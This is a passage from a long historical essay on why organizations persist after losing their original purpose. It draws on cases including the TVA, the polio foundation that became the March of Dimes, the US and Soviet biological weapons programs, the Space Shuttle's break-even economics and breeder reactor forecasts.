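Philip Selznick did fieldwork in 1942 and 1943 at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress had created to develop a poor region spanning seven states. Its dams would soon power the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Talking About Organizations' *Institutionalization* describes the agency's existence as controversial. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick argued that the agency protected itself by bringing potential opponents into its decision-making, which he called *co-optation*. For example, the TVA ran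 its farm program through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to a lobby of better-off farmers.

This won TVA local allies while private power companies were attacking it, but they also changed what it did. Its agricultural staff sided against a federal agency that helped poor farmers, and TVA stopped buying wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. TVA kept its electricity program and gave up smaller goals to protect it.

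TVA's leaders described the arrangement as grass-roots democracy. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* judges that David Lilienthal, TVA's best-known director, portrayed self-serving compromises as visionary ideals. An outsider who relied on his account would have missed the change. But co-optation may be only part of the explanation. *Power Plays*, a later history re-examining Selznick's book, stresses New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination" in TVA's early development.

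### Blau: success creates a search for new goals

Peter Blau thought that organizations could also become more ambitious. For *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), he observed officials at a state employment office and a federal agency that inspected businesses. He found plenty of goal displacement. When supervisors at the employment office counted interviews, the staff held as many as they could, whether or not anyone got a job. But he also argued that organizations go through a "succession of goals", in which reaching one goal creates pressure to find another, because an organization has to motivate its members and justify its existence.

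Blau disagreed with Merton about why officials cling to rules. Merton thought they had absorbed the rules too well, but Blau thought they clung to them out of insecurity, and that officials who felt secure were readier to take on something new. If Blau is right, an organization can give up an old purpose more easily when its staff know they will keep their jobs.

### The polio foundation, 1938 to 1965

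President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938 to fight polio. Basil O'Connor, his former law partner, led it for more than thirty years. The foundation paid for research and patients' care with small gifts that its 3,100 county chapters collected from tens of millions of people.

*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the foundation's archives to show how early its leaders expected its mission to end. In 1951 Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine with the foundation's money. O'Connor told his friend Melvin Glasser that he felt like the head of General Motors and that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He invited Glasser to be "in charge of worrying".

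Glasser began with opinion research. In early 1954 the Gallup organization surveyed 2,000 people, and Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The results suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other diseases if it kept its volunteers and local chapters. O'Connor said that closing it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

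Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new mission. One was that the problem should threaten people in every region and class, so that the foundation could keep collecting small gifts from many people. Looking for a disease that suited its fundraising was a fairly clear case of goal displacement. The foundation's leaders passed over geriatrics partly because O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters, although Glasser considered aging a huge public health concern. They rejected mental illness partly because volunteers would have had too little to do.

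Other considerations were more respectable. Glasser looked for problems that other national agencies were neglecting, and the leaders preferred problems that had solutions and where the foundation could use its expertise in viruses.

On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that the Salk vaccine was safe and effective. The founding goal was in sight, though people still had to get vaccinated and thousands of patients still needed care. In November 1956 O'Connor, Glasser and two colleagues met in the Bahamas and chose arthritis and birth defects as the organization's next targets. O'Connor announced the new program in July 1958, at a press conference broadcast nationwide on radio and television. He shortened the name to the National Foundation and called it a "flexible force" that could take on new health problems as they arose.

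The foundation changed its purpose openly, so this was not rationale drift. Its leaders had even considered whether it had to close, though the surveys they commissioned were mostly about how it could continue.

Few donors were interested in a flexible force. Donations peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and began falling sharply once the vaccine succeeded. The new mission came three years later, so it did not cause the decline, but it did not stop it either, and donations kept falling for a decade. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. In 1960 O'Connor stopped paying for polio patients' care, although he had promised to continue. Headquarters also merged chapters to save money, and more volunteers left than expected.

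The foundation recovered after it narrowed its purpose. In 1964 it handed its arthritis program to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation and concentrated on birth defects. The 1965 campaign brought the first increase in donations in ten years. In the 1970s the foundation took the name of its old fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. When Baghdady and Maddock wrote, its revenue exceeded $244 million a year. Consumer prices had risen nearly eightfold since 1954, the peak year for donations, so that revenue was worth only about half of what the public gave then.

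### Sills: why it could survive

The sociologist David Sills based *The Volunteers* (1957) on the Columbia interviews and expected the foundation to find a new goal. The foundation announced one a year later, but its leaders had already chosen it privately when the book appeared.

Part of his explanation was legal structure. The chapters belonged to a single national corporation, so headquarters could change the program without winning a vote in each county. A failed merger supports this explanation. The separate Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation agreed to join O'Connor's organization, but its own chapters voted the plan down.

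The rest of Sills's explanation concerned the volunteers. Many had joined because a friend asked them or because they thought good citizens should. They saw the foundation as a way to get things done, whichever disease it fought, so the end of polio would not remove their reason for belonging.

Sills was right that the foundation would survive, but he seems to have overestimated the volunteers' flexibility. Many chapters still thought of themselves as "the Polio Foundation" in 1960, and ending patient care was wrenching for them. The foundation had also commissioned the interviews, and it did so while people still feared polio, which was a poor time to learn what volunteers would do once the fear had gone.

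### Two movements that found no new purpose

In *Organizational Transformation* (1955), Sheldon Messinger studied the decline of the Townsend movement. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within the month. He promised this would end both the Depression and poverty in old age. Clubs formed across the country to support him. Congress never adopted the plan, but Social Security and the wartime recovery removed much of the need for it.

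The leaders still had an organization to pay for, so they began promoting goods such as vitamin pills. The clubs held card parties. Most members drifted away, and many who stayed came largely to socialize. Messinger concluded that the leaders had shifted from pursuing the pension plan to keeping the organization alive.

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, campaigned for total abstinence and several other causes, including votes for women. It kept demanding abstinence even after the United States, which had banned alcohol in 1920, ended the ban in 1933, but its leadership and its attitude toward drinkers changed. In *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, Joseph Gusfield (1955) compared the occupations of local leaders' husbands between 1885 and 1950. The leadership had moved down the social scale as drinking became respectable among the well-off. Earlier members had hoped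 to rescue poor drinkers, while those of the 1950s resented prosperous ones.

The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment achieved its goal of repeal in December 1933 and dissolved within weeks. Several of its leaders kept campaigning together, and the following year they founded the American Liberty League, which opposed Roosevelt's economic policies.

### Zald and Ash: conditions for survival

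Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash (1966), in *Social Movement Organizations*, used such cases to argue that Michels had described one possible outcome among several. Which one occurs, they proposed, depends on the organization and its surroundings:

- After success, an organization with a specific goal is more likely to vanish than one with a broad goal.
- An organization that other organizations created is more likely to vanish after success than one with its own ties to individual supporters.
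- An organization is less likely to vanish if it tries to change individuals and offers members friendship than if it offers only the chance to change society.
- An organization that demands a lot of its members is more likely to take on new goals than one that anybody can join.
- Michels's pattern is most likely in a "becalmed" movement, which is neither winning nor collapsing and has jobs and other material rewards to offer.

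The polio foundation had a specific goal and was easy to join, which should have hurt its chances of survival, but its direct ties to millions of donors and volunteers should have improved them. Zald and Ash do not say how to weigh these conditions, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with some of their propositions. The propositions are more useful as a list of things to check than for predicting whether an organization will survive.

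### Where the theories disagree

The first four theories can all explain why an organization continues, so its survival alone is not enough to choose between them. They differ more on who chooses the next goal and who loses by it. Some of these implications do not appear in the original works.

| Theory | Why the organization continues | Who chooses what it does next | What happens to members or clients |
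|---|---|---|---|
| Michels | Officials need their jobs and status | Paid leaders, who avoid risk | Members grumble but stay |
| Merton | Staff value the rules for themselves | Nobody, because the routine continues | Clients with unusual cases suffer |
| Selznick | It needs outside support | Leaders together with powerful allies | Groups without power lose out |
| Blau | Success creates a need for new work | Leaders and staff, who may aim higher | Members gain a new reason to stay |

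Four men chose the polio foundation's new goal, as Michels would have predicted, but they chose a larger task than the one they had finished, which fits Blau better. The volunteers' departure fits neither account well. The members Michels described tolerated their leaders because they believed they needed them, and workers had few other ways to defend their interests. Americans who lost interest in the polio foundation could stop donating.

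Leaders may therefore have to consult members who can easily leave. Sheila Cannon and Karin Kreutzer (2018), in *Mission accomplished?*, followed two Irish peacebuilding organizations for six years after the peace process in Northern Ireland had made their work seem finished. Both gradually lost donors and members. According to Rakesh's summary in *Nonprofit Version 2.0*, one organization hired a new chief executive, brought in outside consultants and shed old members, and it shrank. The other worked with its members to develop a new purpose based on its founding values, and kept operating at about the same level. Consultation may have helped, but with two cases it is also possible that the second organization was healthier to begin with and therefore able to consult.

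### Few cases, and little danger to strangers

These theories rest on about half a dozen organizations, most of which were still operating when sociologists studied them, so closure may be more common than the literature suggests. Rakesh cites a 2007 study in which Spanish nonprofit associations closed mainly because they had completed their missions. Political scientists later began to address the same problem for government by counting agencies that had ended as well as those that survived.

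The new goals in these cases also put few strangers at risk. The polio foundation's most dangerous work, testing a new vaccine on hundreds of thousands of children in 1954, served its founding goal. Its later work on arthritis and birth defects put no comparable group at risk. Donors who disliked the change could stop giving, and the loss of income put pressure on headquarters until it found a purpose they would support. People who live near a weapons laboratory have no donations to withhold, and the legislators who fund it may live far away.

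## 1969 to 1992: one biological weapons program ends and another grows

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had a secret program to turn diseases into weapons, and officials in both countries doubted that such weapons were much use beside nuclear ones. President Richard Nixon ended the American program in November 1969. About two years later the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its program, a few months before signing a treaty that banned these weapons.

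### What the weapons were for

The United States founded its biological weapons program in 1943. According to *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), the country invested in chemical and biological weapons to counter their possible use by Germany and its allies, and later by the Soviet Union. This rationale assumed that an enemy might use such weapons and that the way to deter it was to have the same kind. The second assumption was reasonable in 1943, when nobody had an atomic bomb. According to Time's *Defense*, the Pentagon still insisted in 1969 that the weapons were necessary to match Soviet capability.

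The Soviet program's founding rationale is harder to identify. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that when the program began in 1928, neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy and no other country had such a program. But Russian commanders knew what disease could do, since it had caused more casualties in their armies than weapons had in three successive wars (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). After 1945, Soviet officials could also cite the American, British and Canadian programs. In August 1967, a secret decree reviewed the evidence of a large American effort and called for corresponding Soviet preparations.

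A scientist from the Soviet biological weapons program later said that it was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas thinks the program had lost support mainly because Soviet biology was backward and because most top defense officials believed that nuclear weapons were far superior to biological ones.

### The American review

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, asked for the review that ended the American biological weapons program. On April 30, 1969, he urged Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to have the National Security Council study chemical and biological weapons at once, because he expected growing criticism of them. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified papers, connects that criticism to the Vietnam War. On May 28 Kissinger ordered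 officials to examine the threat from such weapons, the uses of American ones, the aims of research and stockpiling, and whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using these weapons in war.

By October the staff of the National Security Council had concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine. A government that wanted to retaliate with them would first have to recognize that an outbreak was an attack, and then wait for its own weapons to make people ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, both sides would be using nuclear weapons, so biological ones would probably be redundant. Nuclear weapons had thus removed the deterrence rationale for biological ones, just as missiles had removed the rationale for the B-70 bomber.

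This argument applied whether or not the Soviet Union had biological weapons, because even if the Soviets attacked with disease, retaliating in kind would be a poor response. The staff admitted that intelligence on the subject was very limited and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable".

The staff's four options were to keep a full capability, only weapons meant to incapacitate people, research for both offense and defense, or only defensive research. Laird's office recommended the last, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

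Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy defended the Joint Chiefs' position at a meeting on October 30, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Kissinger asked why the United States would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones. Vannoy said it would depend on the degree of destruction desired, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy's better argument was that a strict future treaty on nuclear arms might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological capability with nothing to match it. He also thought purely defensive research was pointless, because nobody could test a defense without offensive weapons.

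Scientists outside the military gave Kissinger further reasons to end the program. The president's science advisers had already recommended renouncing biological weapons and destroying the stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, gave him studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of little use. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists unpublished papers that Meselson wrote for Kissinger. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. A country that already had nuclear weapons therefore had a reason to discourage interest in biological weapons, which were cheaper.

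Nixon announced his decision on November 25. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Kissinger recorded that the United States would renounce all biological warfare and confine its program to defensive research, which officials would review every year. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that the program had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort when the government gave it up. Nixon also wanted credit, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this.

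The closure was incomplete. The memorandum allowed research into offensive uses where it was necessary for defense, so outsiders could not easily tell permitted work from forbidden work. The CIA also kept a small stockpile in violation of Nixon's order, as a Senate investigation revealed in 1975.

### Biopreparat

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text, removing a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Leitenberg places the Soviet decision to expand the weapons program at the end of 1971, while Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971. On either dating, the Soviet leadership had probably decided to expand the program before its representatives signed the convention.

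The most influential advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a civilian chemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. For decades the party had suppressed genetics in favor of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. According to a scientist who later defected, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that national defense required applying the new biotechnology to weapons. The defector had not read the memo but had heard about it from friends.

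Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological warfare and saw it as a way to gain power and money for the scientists he favored. General Yefim Smirnov, who had worked on biological weapons since the 1940s, was the main advocate inside the General Staff.

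Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organization that claimed to make pharmaceuticals. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program, across Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. Jonathan Tucker gives a slightly higher figure in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), with five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Published accounts put the staff in the tens of thousands at its peak, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), an article about Leitenberg and Zilinskas's then-new history of the program.

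### Did Soviet officials believe the Americans were cheating?

After 1969 the Soviet Union could no longer point to a known American program to justify its own, so officials said that the Americans were continuing theirs in secret. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended compulsory briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. One version of the story explained the visible closure of American laboratories by saying that the forbidden work had moved to universities and private companies.

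The Soviets had some grounds for suspicion. In August 1972 their health minister toured former American weapons facilities and complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion of the facilities to cancer research had hardly begun, and he saw one building much as the Army had left it. The CIA's stockpile was a small but real violation, and Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet program. But they came too late to explain the original decision to expand it.

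American deception may have contributed to the Soviet program's growth earlier. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

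Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as the Bangor Daily News reported. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the deception enlarged one part of a program that the leadership already wanted. Leitenberg relies mainly on interviews with former officials and scientists. He adds that the deception does not appear in the available Central Committee papers, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about what people believed in 1971.

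Soviet intelligence never found a site in the United States where the supposed weapons work was going on, which is the best evidence that top Soviet officials did not sincerely believe in it. Zilinskas infers that the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped. He adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. The Soviet government had also been falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, so some officials knew from experience that such charges could be invented. Many laboratory scientists and middle-ranking officers probably believed the briefings, but their superiors had better information and therefore less excuse for doing so.

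Failing to find a hidden program is only weak evidence against it. Suppose a Soviet analyst in 1972 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Americans are cheating, and that a year of spying would miss a hidden program 95 times in 100. His estimate should fall to about 49 percent after one year without a discovery, and to about 26 percent after twenty, if each year's search is independent of the others. If he assumes that the Americans can hide anything, his estimate should stay at 50 percent however long he searches. Spying could test his suspicion only slowly, and only if he accepted that a search might succeed. Inspections would have been much quicker, but the treaty did not provide for them.

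Americans who suspected a secret Soviet program also lacked proof for years, but their suspicion was correct. A rationale that no evidence can refute may still be true, but nobody can use it to decide when to end a program.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military biological plant in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city in the Urals. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 68 people died. When the American government asked about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found the explanation plausible.

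Outsiders could not check the Soviet explanation on site until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak, acknowledged that military work had caused it. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples from the victims, and in 1993 they and American colleagues published findings that pointed to inhaled spores rather than infected food.

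Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The researchers interviewed families and worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979. In November 1994 they reported in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military compound. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on April 2. Bad meat was very unlikely to have caused this pattern.

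After the deaths, Soviet officials treated the production plant's location as the problem and did not reconsider the program. They closed the plant and moved its work to Kazakhstan. They had reacted in much the same way in 1937, after a scientist at an institute outside Moscow unknowingly infected himself with plague, traveled to the capital and infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island.

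### Why only one program faced a real review

The American papers were also top secret, so secrecy alone does not explain why the outcomes differed. Decision-makers in Washington got information and advice from officials and scientists who did not depend on the weapons. The Politburo let the General Staff take the lead on military programs, and it heard about biology from a man whose field would receive the money. According to Leitenberg, military officials habitually lied even to the Politburo. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how their superiors had reached the decision, much as compartmentalization at Los Alamos had kept scientists from learning about targets.

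The American program also had fewer defenders. Kissinger remarked in October 1969 that it had a low priority, and some of its laboratories could switch to cancer research. In the Soviet Union, weapons money was helping to rebuild a whole science, so closing the program would have threatened dozens of institutes.

Secrecy later made the Soviet program harder to stop. From November 1986, Politburo officials discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the program. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Closing it openly would have meant admitting that his country had been breaking the treaty since 1975.

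Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to abolish it. The military officials who had run it kept their positions. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September on visits to the military laboratories, but by 1996 the talks on how to carry out the visits had failed. In 2014 three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Leitenberg could not say when, or whether, all of the work had ended.

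Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the countries also differed in their politics, press and enemies. The Soviet evidence is also thin. In *Book Review*, an assessment of the 2012 history, Carus (2014) writes that almost nothing is known about the military role the Soviets assigned to these weapons. The Soviets may still have had a rationale for them. The Soviet Union and China fought along their border in 1969, and the General Staff worried about facing China's huge population across 4,300 kilometers. The delivery systems that Leitenberg could confirm would have reached China and Europe but, in the United States, only Alaska.

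The American review did not end every program whose rationale was weak. The same officials examined chemical weapons at the same meetings, where some argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack. Kissinger thought it inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if an enemy attacked Western Europe. But Laird and the Joint Chiefs wanted to be able to retaliate with chemical weapons, and Nixon kept them.

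## 1969 to 2026: the Space Shuttle and breeder reactors live on new forecasts

Supporters of a program that has lost its purpose can defend it with a forecast of future demand. Nobody can check the forecast until years later, when the program has already spent most of the money. The American Space Shuttle lost its planned destination before the shuttle was built, and NASA then justified the program by predicting hundreds of cheap satellite launches. Several governments developed breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they burn, because they expected uranium to run short. When it didn't, supporters predicted a later shortage or proposed other uses for the reactors.

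### A shuttle without a station

In 1969 NASA's leaders proposed three space stations in Earth orbit, a fourth around the Moon and a lunar base. A fleet of reusable shuttles would fly between the ground and the three nearer stations (Woods 2003). The Nixon administration would not pay for all this, so NASA put off the stations and asked for the shuttle alone.

The Shuttle now needed a new justification and a cheaper design. In May 1971 the White House budget office proposed capping NASA's spending at $3.2 billion a year. The NASA official George Low responded with a plan to spend no more than $1 billion on the Shuttle in any year (Heppenheimer, *The Space Shuttle Decision*, 1999).

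NASA had also hired Mathematica, a consulting firm, to find out whether a reusable launcher would pay for itself. Klaus Heiss directed the study with Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (1972), they noted that the public often identified the Shuttle with large space stations. They argued that the economic case did not depend on human spaceflight, because the Shuttle could launch satellites for NASA, the military and private companies.

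Nixon endorsed the Shuttle on January 5, 1972. The final study is dated January 31, although its authors had reported favorable results the previous May. In *Space Shuttle*, a summary of the plan, NASA estimated that development would cost about $5.5 billion and promised a vehicle that would replace most existing rockets and be operational before 1980.

### The break-even sum

Heiss and Morgenstern compared the cost of flying the same missions from 1979 to 1990 on throwaway rockets and on the Shuttle. NASA and the Defense Department supplied the list of missions. The shorter version came to 514 Shuttle flights, about 43 a year, and the longer one to 624. The study's yearly figures for the shorter list add up as follows, in 1970 dollars:

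| | Existing rockets | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and launching the vehicles | $12.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Developing, building and refurbishing satellites | $29.8 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Total | $42.0 billion | $34.7 billion |

The Shuttle would save nothing on launches, because its development cost would offset the lower cost per flight. Each flight would cost about $9.3 million, well above the $1 million to $2.5 million that, according to Heppenheimer, NASA had aimed for in 1969. All the savings would come from satellites, which the Shuttle could bring back for repair and reuse. To reach satellites in high orbits, it would need a second reusable vehicle, the Space Tug.

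Most of the costs would come in the 1970s and most of the savings in the 1980s, so the analysis discounted future dollars by 10 percent a year above inflation, the rate the budget office recommended. At that rate, a dollar saved in 1985 counts as 29 cents in 1972. The Shuttle would cost $3.1 billion more than existing rockets through 1978 and save $10.4 billion afterward. Discounted to 1972, these sums are $2.2 billion and $3.3 billion, a gain of $1.1 billion. The gain is only about $0.3 billion when the Shuttle is compared with an improved family of throwaway rockets.

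The paper's result was the highest up-front cost that a given number of flights would justify. For 514 flights it was $10.2 billion, or $19.8 million per flight. The expected up-front cost, including the tug, launch sites and five Shuttles, was $7.5 billion. At $19.8 million per flight, justifying that cost would take about 380 flights over twelve years, or 32 a year. The paper's own curve was not quite proportional and gave a break-even point of about 30 flights a year, or 25 with the longer list of military missions.

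These assumptions had some basis. By the study's measure, American launches in the late 1960s had been equivalent to more than 50 Shuttle flights a year, and a 10 percent discount rate is a severe test for a project with distant benefits. Heiss and Morgenstern also warned that it would be improper to justify the Shuttle by the number of flights it made possible; someone had to show that the country needed those flights. But their mission list came from the agencies that would fly the missions, and they admitted that secrecy made it hard to tell whether the military missions were needed. By 1973, when GAO reviewed NASA's cost estimates, the list had 581 flights.

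### The same sum with the flights that happened

The Shuttle flew 135 times between April 1981 and July 2011. At $19.8 million each, those flights justify about $2.7 billion of up-front cost, little more than a third of the $7.5 billion. Even this is an overestimate, because most of the flights came after 1990 and discounting would reduce their value. The Shuttle flew fewer than 40 times in the years the study covered, which justifies less than $0.8 billion.

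That calculation still assumes flights were cheap. *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke 2011), which draws on work with Radford Byerly, reports an average of about $1.2 billion per launch from 1982 to 2010, in 2010 dollars. The $9.3 million forecast becomes about $41 million when adjusted with the price index in Pielke's table, so the actual cost was nearly 30 times as high. On the study's figures, each flight would have replaced about $24 million of rocket costs and saved $14 million on satellites. Together these savings come to about $170 million in 2010 prices, so more flights at $1.2 billion each would only have added to the loss.

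The low flight rate explains much of the cost per flight, because NASA had to pay for staff and facilities no matter how often the Shuttle flew. From 1991 to 2010 the program spent about $4.7 billion a year and made 4.7 flights a year. If the same money had paid for 43 flights a year, each would have cost about $110 million, still more than twice the forecast. Mises Daily's *Was the Space Shuttle Worth It?* cites a lower NASA estimate of about $860 million per launch, but that figure adds dollars from different decades without adjusting for inflation.

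NASA kept forecasting frequent Shuttle flights. Its booklet *More, Better, Cheaper* projected more than fifty a year once the system was fully operational. The Shuttle's busiest year was 1985, when it flew nine times. NASA never built the reusable Space Tug, so the Shuttle could not reach most of the satellites that were supposed to produce the savings. By 1992, the critics Pielke and Byerly had used eight years of operations to predict about eight flights a year for the next two decades, which was still too high. People in the program could have known by about 1990, and probably earlier, that the premise of cheap launches was false.

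### The flight rate and the two accidents

On January 28, 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint whose rubber seals worked badly in the cold. Engineers at the company that made the booster had advised against launching. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

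NASA was trying to build up to 24 flights a year, which was still below Mathematica's break-even point. The commission also found that this effort had compressed crew training, left the program short of spare parts and drawn attention to immediate problems at the expense of longer-term ones. It blamed the country's reliance on the Shuttle as its main launcher for "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

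The Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. The board's list of organizational causes included compromises NASA had made to get the Shuttle approved, years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. The schedule pressure had once come from satellite customers, but by then it came from a deadline for assembling the International Space Station.

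Neither investigation found that the traffic forecasts of 1972 had caused an accident. That link is an inference, and later writers disagree about how the pressure to fly worked. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in the 1990s that NASA's managers gradually came to accept damage to the seals after earlier flights survived it, and that they did not knowingly gamble with Challenger to keep to the schedule. If Vaughan is right, the pressure did harm over several years by changing what managers considered normal, and the final argument about the cold mattered less.

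### What the Shuttle was for after 1986

When the Space Shuttle ran late and over budget in the 1970s, President Jimmy Carter reviewed whether to continue the program. A key reason for keeping it was that the military needed the Shuttle to launch surveillance satellites, according to Explaining Science's *July 8 2011 the final mission* (2016).

After the Challenger accident, President Ronald Reagan ended the Shuttle's role in launching commercial satellites, and the military moved most of its satellites back to single-use rockets. The Shuttle was openly no longer justified as a cheap launcher, but NASA built a new orbiter to replace Challenger. The Shuttle's main job gradually became the one NASA had proposed in 1969, serving a space station. In 1993, the station project survived in the House of Representatives by one vote. Each project now helped justify the other, since the Shuttle would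 carry the station's parts and the station would give it a destination.

In January 2004, after the Columbia accident, President George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire the Shuttle once it finished assembling the International Space Station. This gave the program a real stop condition, and NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, about a year late.

Defenders can point to the completed space station and to the astronauts who repaired the Hubble Space Telescope. In Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), Pielke instead judges the program by NASA's early-1970s forecast of 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million. The Shuttle failed by that standard. Its achievements have value, but officials had accepted its costs in expectation of other benefits.

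### Why governments wanted breeder reactors

Most nuclear reactors run on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction but turns into plutonium when it absorbs a neutron. A breeder reactor has a core of concentrated fuel, usually plutonium, surrounded by a "blanket" of uranium-238. Fast neutrons escaping from the core turn uranium in the blanket into plutonium, so the reactor can make more fuel than it consumes. Breeders could extract up to a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of uranium as ordinary reactors do.

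Water would slow the neutrons in a breeder reactor, so engineers cool the core with liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. If the core melts and collapses, it can become more reactive and blow itself apart. Breeder programs also have to separate plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can be made into bombs. In 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion using the first plutonium it had separated for its breeder program.

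In Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, a history for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Frank von Hippel identifies four assumptions behind these programs. Uranium was scarce, breeders would soon be as cheap as ordinary reactors, they would be as safe and reliable, and governments could manage the risk that plutonium would spread. Von Hippel concludes that all four were wrong. The panel consists of arms-control experts, who have their own reasons to dislike plutonium, but the forecasts are a matter of record:

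| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| About 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear power in the United States by 2008 (US Atomic Energy Commission, 1974) | About 100 gigawatts |
| Up to 4,450 gigawatts worldwide by 2000 (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1974) | About 370 gigawatts in 2007 |
| 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000 (André Giraud, head of the French atomic energy commission, 1976) | None of the size he had in mind was operating |
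| Commercial breeders in Japan in the 1970s (Japanese plan of 1956) | "2050 or later" (Japanese plan of 2006) |

The American forecast implied that nuclear plants alone would produce about four times as much electricity as the whole country used in 2008. Uranium rose from $6 to $40 a pound between 1973 and 1976 because buyers expected the same nuclear boom. The increase seemed to support the fear of scarcity, but it was not independent evidence. By the mid-1980s the price had fallen to about $15.

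Breeders also have a break-even point, which depends on the price of uranium. Von Hippel thinks most people now expect breeders to cost at least 25 percent more to build than ordinary reactors, a difference of about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. With a 10 percent annual charge for capital and a plant running 90 percent of the time, that adds about 1.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour. Uranium at $130 a kilogram adds only 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from an ordinary reactor. Even if a breeder needed no uranium and its fuel cost nothing extra to process, uranium would have to reach about $560 a kilogram for the breeder to break even. From 1970 to 2009, uranium sold for less than $50 a kilogram except during price peaks in the late 1970s and after 2005.

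### Clinch River, Superphénix and Monju

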